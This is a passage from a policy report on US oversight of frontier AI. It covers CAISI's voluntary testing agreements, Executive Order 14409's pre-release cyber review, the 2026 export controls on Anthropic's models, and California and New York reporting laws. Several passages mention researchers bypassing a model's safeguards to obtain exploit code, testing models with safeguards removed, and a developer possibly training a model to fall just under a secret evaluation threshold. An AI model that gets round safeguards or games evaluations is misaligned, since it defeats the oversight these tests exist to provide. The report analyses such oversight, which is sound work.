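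The good evidence about hardware comes partly from compulsory disclosure. SpaceX reported its chip count in a filing that securities law requires, and data center owners describe their generators because they need air-quality permits. No comparable federal rule requires a developer to describe a training run in advance. To learn about one before the company announces it, officials would have to compel an answer under section 705 or get the developer to cooperate.

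## Voluntary testing agreements with the Commerce Department

Besides compulsory reporting, the Commerce Department had voluntary testing agreements as a source of information about frontier models. In August 2024, two weeks before BIS proposed its quarterly reports, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the department's NIST, test their major new models. The revocation left the institute and its agreements in place, and the institute's successor has since signed agreements with three more developers.

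### The 2024 agreements

Each company signed its own memorandum of understanding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The institute and the companies would also study how to measure dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

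*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so the institute could not have asked a court to order a test if OpenAI had withheld its next model. NIST's announcement also did not define a "major" model or specify how long before release the institute would get one. The Congressional Research Service later noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency and did not include every frontier company.

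### Why the institute outlived Biden's order

NIST described the institute as "established following" Biden's order and said the institute's tests built on that order. This made the institute an obvious target when Trump ordered a review in January 2025 of everything agencies had done under Biden's policy. Neither of Trump's January orders mentioned the institute, but his officials could have closed it.

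The agreements did not have to end with Biden's order, partly for legal reasons. The Commerce Department, rather than the order itself, had set up the institute inside an existing agency, so revoking the order removed one justification for the institute's work but did not abolish it. The companies had also volunteered, so their agreements did not depend on section 4.2 or the DPA.

Trump's officials also made use of the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the center to have a larger budget, describes the change as a shift toward national security risks and foreign AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended many tasks for CAISI, such as recruiting AI experts into government, developing tests, monitoring the field and sharing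 what it learned. As IFP points out, the plan does not legally require these tasks.

Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". By mid-October CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Nearly everything known about its testing dates from before this change.

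### The October 2024 memorandum and its replacement

For its first two months, the testing program had little written instruction from the president. That changed on 24 October 2024, when Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, made the institute the government's main point of contact for voluntary tests of frontier models, both before and after release. The document is also known as NSM-25. It gave the institute several specific jobs:

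- By 22 April 2025 it had to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, for help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and for malicious behavior without human direction.
- It had to share the results with the developers, the president's national security adviser and other agencies, along with any fixes that seemed appropriate before release.
- By 21 July 2025, and every year after that, it had to send the president a report on its findings, on whether the developers' fixes had worked, and on how good the available tests were.

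Other agencies had to give the institute the results of their AI tests within 30 days of completing them, because Biden wanted one office to collect what the whole government knew about each model. The Energy Department led the work on nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was to build classified tests of cyber abilities. But Biden made the institute's own testing "subject to private sector cooperation", because a memorandum to agencies cannot oblige a company to provide a model.

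NSM-25 stayed in force for more than 16 months after the revocation, until Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". NSM-25 did call for tests of discrimination and bias where appropriate, but most of its section on the institute covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

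The new memorandum does not mention CAISI and is not addressed to the secretary of commerce. CAISI is still the main contact, but that role now depends only on the secretary's direction. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published a month before the change, attributes the role to Lutnick's direction. A later secretary could give the job to someone else without asking the president. Only NSM-25 required the yearly report to the president and set the 30-day rule for other agencies, so both ended with it unless officials have kept them up by choice.

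### The May 2026 agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). This brought the number of developers with agreements to five.

NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month if the work began with the 2024 agreements. The same sentence in the announcement also covers tests of released models and other research, so the figure is not a count of models tested before release. NIST did not name the models or explain how much work counts as one evaluation.

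According to the announcement, developers "frequently" gave CAISI their models with some or all safeguards removed. Testers from other agencies could take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allowed testing in classified facilities, where officials can run tests that no company can run alone because they use secret information about weapons or foreign hackers' methods.

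Removing the safeguards can change a test result a great deal. For example, a model might know the answers to 450 of 600 questions about dangerous chemistry but refuse to answer 150 of those 450. A tester with ordinary public access would record 300 correct answers (50%), while one with the safeguards off would record 450 (75%). The lower score reflects the risk from an ordinary user, and the higher score is closer to the risk from someone who has removed the refusals or got around them.

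Later that month the Commerce Department removed without explanation the section of its website that described the three new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that testing was continuing.

### What one published test found

CAISI used to publish some of its findings, including research on security vulnerabilities in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI could test those models without an agreement because DeepSeek lets anyone download them. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praised the research in a letter on 30 June 2026, prompted by reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Transformer also reports that the administration halted publication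 that month. In early November, the Associated Press found that the center still was not publishing its research (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, which builds AI tests, released DualChem, a standard set of chemistry questions for comparing models. Scale had developed the benchmark with the center, its partner since February 2025 under a formal research agreement. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government had chosen chemistry as the subject.

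DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions ask about procedures that chemists could use for good or harm, whereas older tests mostly used openly harmful requests. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

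Scale then tried the questions on about 30 frontier models:

- Models typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%, or roughly 400 of the 600.
- Their judgments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'.
- When a model did recognize that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered anyway.
- Models were not noticeably more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

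Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said that the gap between recognizing a risk and acting on it surprised her most. This finding is also the most useful to a developer, because it points to a fault in training that they could try to fix. The accuracy scores are harder to interpret because they measure what a model knows, but not how much further a novice would get with the model than with a search engine and a textbook. Measuring that requires an experiment comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

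Scale ran these tests itself, and FedScoop does not describe any of the models as unreleased or stripped of safeguards. DualChem is therefore a good guide to the kind of question the government wants answered, but it provides much less evidence about what CAISI learns from a developer's private model.

### How the agreements compare with the lost reports

The agreements and the revoked reporting duty overlap on only one subject:

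| What section 4.2 required companies to report | What the testing agreements offer, as NIST describes them |
|---|---|
| Current and planned training runs | No regular notice; officials may hear of a model when its developer arranges a test |
| Who owns and holds the weights | Nothing specific |
| How the company protects training and weights | Nothing specific |
| Results of the company's red-team tests | CAISI's own tests, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
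| Location and power of large clusters | Nothing specific |

NIST says the agreements support "information-sharing", so a developer may, but need not, tell CAISI about its plans or security in conversation.

The agreements are clearly better for red-team testing than section 4.2, which at first relied on whatever tests each developer had chosen to run. CAISI can put the same questions to models from all five developers before release.

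The agreements give much less early warning than the reporting rule BIS proposed. Under that rule, a developer that decided in March on a three-month run starting on 10 August would have notified BIS on 15 April. Under the agreements, CAISI might first see the model in November, nearly seven months later, unless the developer shared an unfinished version. By then the developer would have paid for the run and trained the model, and somebody might already have tried to steal the weights.

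NSPM-11 may fill part of the gap on security. It directed the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing" companies by 3 October 2026. These partnerships can include help with vetting staff, protecting data centers and running joint red-team exercises. A company that accepts such help would probably have to show the NSA how it protects its model weights, but a company with poor security could decline to avoid discussing it.

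### Staff, money and leadership

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, according to IFP. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest came from a $10 million federal technology fund loan that was spread over two years. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them and leave nothing for computing, contractors or office space.

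Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. The Associated Press puts the American budget at an eighth of the British one, but it counts only the $10 million from Congress. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic work and $84 million to do everything the action plan suggests. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October. In January, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop (2026)). But Congress has so far passed only a stopgap for that year, and stopgaps generally keep agencies near their previous funding.

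The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

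Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that in October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. There they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report to a White House office informally.

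Some critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could now soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Under the agreements, developers are giving this office models with the safeguards off, which competitors would like to examine, so a company that suspects the White House of favoring a rival has good reason to share less.

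### Who sees the results

Participating developers learn what CAISI found in their models, and other agencies may too, through the taskforce. The agreements give the public no right to see the results. Section 705(d) of the DPA, which protects the survey answers, does not cover information that companies give voluntarily outside the act. The results are still well protected, because the FOIA exemption for confidential business information would cover much of what a company shares, and officials can classify findings about weapons or cyberattacks.

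Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a nerve agent would itself be dangerous. But it makes CAISI's work hard to judge. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found less or found problems that nobody was free to publish.

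The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they pick. That is too strong a description of what the government knows, because CAISI runs its own tests, but it has become more accurate about what the public can check since CAISI stopped publishing.

### Is testing worth more than paperwork?

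IFP makes the best case for a testing office. Companies keep much of what they know about their models secret, and the briefings policymakers get are rare, general and sanitized. A written report would have the same weakness if nobody in government could tell a thorough red-team test from a superficial one. Running a good test takes skill, because testers have to try different tools and instructions to bring out a model's full ability, then read hundreds of pages of its working to see whether it solved a problem, guessed the answer or failed because the question was faulty. People who do this every week are also better able to read a company's report critically.

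Testing also gives companies an outside opinion before release and access to classified expertise that they could not buy. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer thinks it benefits from the arrangement.

The arrangement's weakness is that it depends on mutual benefit, so it lasts only while both sides want it. A developer has least reason to cooperate when it expects a bad result, for instance with a model that is dangerous, commercially important and weeks from release. It can limit its cooperation without leaving the program by handing over the model late, keeping the safeguards on, or deciding that the model is not a major one. A company that did any of these things under a mandatory survey would risk a subpoena and prosecution.

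Some developers are outside the program. Neither of NIST's announcements names Meta or Amazon, which own two of the five largest AI data centers in the country. CAISI can test their models after release, as it did with DeepSeek's. Testing then may be too late for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

No one has to act on what CAISI finds. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in 2026, and CAISI appears to have tested the model only days earlier. Transformer reports that the outcome depended far more on a struggle among White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders than on the testing. The episode shows that the government can pressure a developer outside the agreements, and it suggests that officials may do so without paying much attention to their own testers.

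The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, a June 2026 bill, would establish CAISI in law, so that a commerce secretary could not simply close it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that the bill's extra funding would let CAISI do "a little bit more" of its present work. According to Transformer, the bill would mainly give that work stability, which would leave developers as free to refuse testing as they are now.

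Section 705 would not easily solve that problem either. It lets officials demand reports and inspect a company's records and property, but Congress wrote it for factories and account books. The government could argue that a model is property and that testing it is a form of inspection. A developer could reply that the law entitles officials only to information the company already has, not to new information generated by using its product. Until a court decides, the government has fairly clear authority to demand a developer's test results, but its authority to run its own tests is doubtful.

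## The pre-release review created in June 2026

On 2 June 2026, about 16 months after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. The order set up a voluntary review, led mainly by security agencies, of models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. It did not bring back reports on training runs. Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, which started a dispute about how voluntary the review is.

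### How Mythos changed the debate

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organizations. Anthropic warned that hackers could use such a model to attack critical computer networks. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's technology council, later recalled that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

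Trump had taken office promising to keep the government out of the industry's way. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes how that approach gave way to interventions in individual companies. His position was easier to maintain while the worst dangers were forecasts, but Mythos already existed, and the networks at risk included the government's own. Officials wanted time to fix flaws before hackers found them. BIS had made a similar argument for quarterly reports in 2024. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the June order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with its recognition that it could not stay uninvolved.

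Trump almost signed an order sooner. On 21 May, CNN reported that he could sign one that day and that one draft gave the government 90 days to review a model before release (New Kerala, *White House to issue an executive order on govt review*, 2026). The White House pulled the draft the same day, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing*. Trump was worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead (O'Brien, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). The order he signed 12 days later allows up to 30 days for review.

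### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Much of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) concerns defense against hackers. Trump told agencies to strengthen federal networks and the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches.

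Section 3 deals with new models. Trump assigned it to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and gave them 60 days, until 1 August. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, which had run the 2024 survey. The review is supposed to work as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
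2. A developer can ask, while a model is still under development, whether it passes. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
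4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come earlier than the public release date that news reports often use. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. The review could also be much shorter, because the order sets the window at "up to" 30 days.

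The threshold covers only cyber abilities. Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model also included help with biological weapons and evading human control. A model that was dangerous in either of those ways but weak at hacking would fall outside the new review, and officials would have to rely on CAISI's voluntary agreements to test it.

Trump cited his general authority under the Constitution and the law and did not invoke the Defense Production Act. The order has no penalty for a developer that does not participate. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

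The Congressional Research Service said the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the problem. It also pointed out that the order relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear who will pay for the new work. Officials may ask participating companies probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results. They could therefore learn some of what section 4.2 had required companies to report, but only if the companies were willing to answer. They would also be storing sensitive details in federal systems that hackers have good reason to attack, a problem BIS had already struggled with.

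### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group. This group included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that officials do not plan to publish the framework.

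Trump's order classifies the test of cyber abilities but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that officials were not going to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on the 4 August meetings, who described these terms to Axios:

- A covered frontier model is a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities that poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
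- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are excluded. Nothing in the framework should be read as restricting them after release.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment. There are limits on which employees may use it, and detailed logs record who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, rather than a single office.

Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible. This makes the test results more accurate, because a developer can change a model a great deal late in training. But it also means officials see the model when the developer has customers waiting and delay is expensive.

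The exclusion of open models is the largest known gap. A review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because a developer can withdraw or fix a closed model later but cannot recall downloaded weights. The White House has not publicly explained the exclusion. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia and an advocate of open models, met Trump and Lutnick the week before the August meetings, but the timing does not show that he influenced the text. Covering open models would also be difficult in practice because many of the leading ones are Chinese. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers do not care about (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). Sources told the *Daily Signal*, a conservative news site, that the administration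 could add open models later.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers complained about the secrecy. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that people in the industry also feared companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. In September, a coalition from the left and the right called for publication. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

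The secrecy matters little today to a small company without a frontier model, but one that hopes to build such a model needs to know how long a review takes, how to secure the model for it, and who might get early access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could read those terms in draft and comment on them. Officials have a good reason to keep the test secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason does not apply to the rules on confidentiality or the choice of trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to using "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

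The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when the legal publication Lawfare ran an article on the questions the framework left open. No list of participants is public either. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

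### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations, for cyber defense. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring every foreign national from using either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

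The letter's export rule did not bar Americans, but Anthropic cut off everyone to make sure it complied. It announced this the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Commerce acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the researchers' report, but other researchers with access to the report and those models could check the claim.

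The company had also spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, but this did not prevent a ban three days after release. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that CAISI handled such assessments (S&P Global (2026)). According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers had tested both the original safeguards and an improved set, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after 12 June, and safeguards can be strong overall and still have a specific weakness. Even so, it is unclear what finding justified the letter.

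### The legal basis for the letter

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for exports it could previously make without one. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. This letter cited two sources of authority, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies:

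- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

Neither the DPA nor Executive Order 14409 played a part. The main legal difficulty is that a person who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not the model itself. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think BIS does not already have that power.

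Export law treats the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to release, because a user who asks enough questions can train another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument doubtful. The regulations exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the rule on releases inside the country, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model probably isn't a release just because a user could copy the model through its answers.

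The letter was also much broader than its second source of authority, Section 744.22, which concerns particular countries. Commerce required a license for every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

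No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could use the same theory again, and whoever it targets next could still contest it on the same grounds.

### How the standoff ended

On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5. The group comprised more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report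 more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick based the decision on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to require licenses again if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

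Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It promised to give the government expanded early access to a model and its safeguards when the model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security. It also promised to tell officials about serious methods of bypassing those safeguards, send them its reports on hackers before publication, and supply computing power for their tests.

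The standoff left the government with a continuing source of information from one developer, backed by a threat. The government could have demanded some of the same facts under section 705, but Commerce instead stopped a product on an untested reading of export law and then negotiated for the information. Its immediate aim seems to have been to suspend the model, which section 705 would not have allowed.

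### Whether the review is voluntary in practice

OpenAI was the next company to release a major model. On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers approved by the administration. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI described the arrangement as a temporary step that should not become the long-term default. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, and the model came out the next day, 13 days after the limited preview.

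In June the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models for review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*), and in August Meta attended the meeting on the framework. On 21 July Google said that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

Kessler linked the review to export controls when Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in Trump's order. S&P Global reports that he also said such letters, unlike export licenses, do not need sign-off from other departments. A developer that skips the review could therefore receive a letter with little warning.

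Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued in August that all this amounts to a licensing system, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Trump promised in June that there would be no mandatory licensing, but within two weeks his commerce secretary had taken an Anthropic model off the market. After seeing this, OpenAI agreed to a limited launch, and the government then approved the full one. Conner says officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, all without a law from Congress. He considers the two main kinds of regulation in Biden's 2023 order small by comparison.

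Conner worries most about favoritism. Because the rules are secret, he writes, a president could name his own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other party's, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor his family has invested in release its own. These cases are hypothetical, but the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so Anthropic had reason to wonder whether officials would treat it the same way as its rivals.

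*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the Lawfare article of 13 October, still called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The open questions included which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner's view also has support on the right. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argued on 26 June that the order's tests were voluntary in name but had in practice created an involuntary preapproval system, and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

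Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any licensing requirement, and section 3 describes the framework as voluntary. An article in Just Security adds that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress. Courts would quickly block any attempt to require permits without that statutory authority.

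This is a good answer to the claim that the order itself requires a license, but it does not address the June letter, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorizes and Commerce relied on export law. The controls ended before any judge ruled on them. A developer that is losing revenue every day has a strong reason to settle. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and Bove notes that an open fight with the administration could have interfered with that.

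"Licensing" is still too strong a word for what is publicly known. Under a licensing system, releasing a product without permission is illegal, but no known rule forbids a developer to release a model without a review. The evidence for Conner's view is mainly one 18-day ban and one 13-day delay, both from the weeks before the framework was finished. Developers can legally refuse a review, but they risk BIS restricting the model afterward. No developer is publicly known to have taken that risk.

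The two sides are closer on what should replace the arrangement. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic wrote on the day of the ban that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. Both object mainly to how officials used the power.

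### Testing abilities instead of counting computation

Biden's reporting duty and Trump's review apply at different points in a model's development:

| | Section 4.2 of Biden's order | Trump's review |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training | A classified test of cyber ability |
| Who can tell whether a model is covered | The developer, from its own plans | The director of the NSA |
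| When the government learns of it | Before or during training | Mainly in the last weeks before release |
| What the government receives | Written reports on plans, security and tests | Access to the model |
| Open models | Covered | Excluded |
| Penalty for refusing | A fine or prison under the DPA | None in the order |

Testing a model's abilities is a more direct way to find out whether it is dangerous than measuring the computation used to train it, and can catch small models that a computing threshold misses. Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber may be an example. Flash is Google's name for its faster and cheaper models, so this one might never have reached 10^26 operations, but its purpose makes it an obvious candidate for a cyber test.

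A model's hacking ability is difficult to measure because it has no fixed value. Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, observes that a model can look unremarkable in isolated testing and become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other software and real networks. The result also depends on how many attempts the testers allow. If the threshold were solving 50% of a set of hacking tasks, a model with a 40% chance of solving each task in a single attempt would fall short. With three independent attempts per task, its chance of solving each one would rise to 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, and it would reach the threshold. Officials have to choose one of these measures, and developers can't predict the result unless they know which one officials chose.

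Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests combining the two approaches. Officials would keep the tests classified but publish a simpler screen, based on computation or ability, so developers would know whether to expect a review. A screen based on computation would also restore some early warning.

Little of that warning remains under the current review. Suppose the developer with the three-month run starting on 10 August plans to give its model to trusted partners on 15 December. Unless the developer chose to approach the government sooner, the government would get access on 15 November at the earliest, seven months after the first notice that BIS's proposed rule would have required.

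The review may also never cover a model that a developer keeps for its own use. The 30-day period is counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so it never starts if no such release is planned. A developer could use a model with exceptional hacking abilities internally for months, or have it help train the next one, without offering it to the government. Under Biden's order, the developer would have had to report the model as soon as it planned the training run.

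## What developers must file with California and New York

A developer that keeps a powerful model for its own staff may never go through the federal review, but state law can still require it to report on that model. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to send a state office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027. Both laws use the same threshold as Biden's revoked order, 10^26 operations.

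California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that, after pressure from the technology industry, the final text imposed lighter requirements on developers than the version legislators had passed. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of it matches California's law word for word.

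### Which developers and models the laws cover

Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations. The statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. BIS's proposed rule left open whether to count those later operations. Under the California statute, a developer cannot stay below the threshold by treating fine-tuning as a separate run, but a small model distilled from a large one would still fall below it.

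A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. New York originally defined large developers by their computing and switched to revenue in the amendment, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

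Smaller frontier developers, like large ones, must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about a model when they release it. The main penalties in both states apply only to large developers, so a start-up that concealed an incident would not face them. Bloomberg Government predicts in *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* that the act will cover a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It describes the act as applying only to large developers, which is slightly too narrow.

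Neither law covers a cloud company that owns a huge computing cluster but trains no models. New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, a condition that models available online can easily meet.

### What developers must publish

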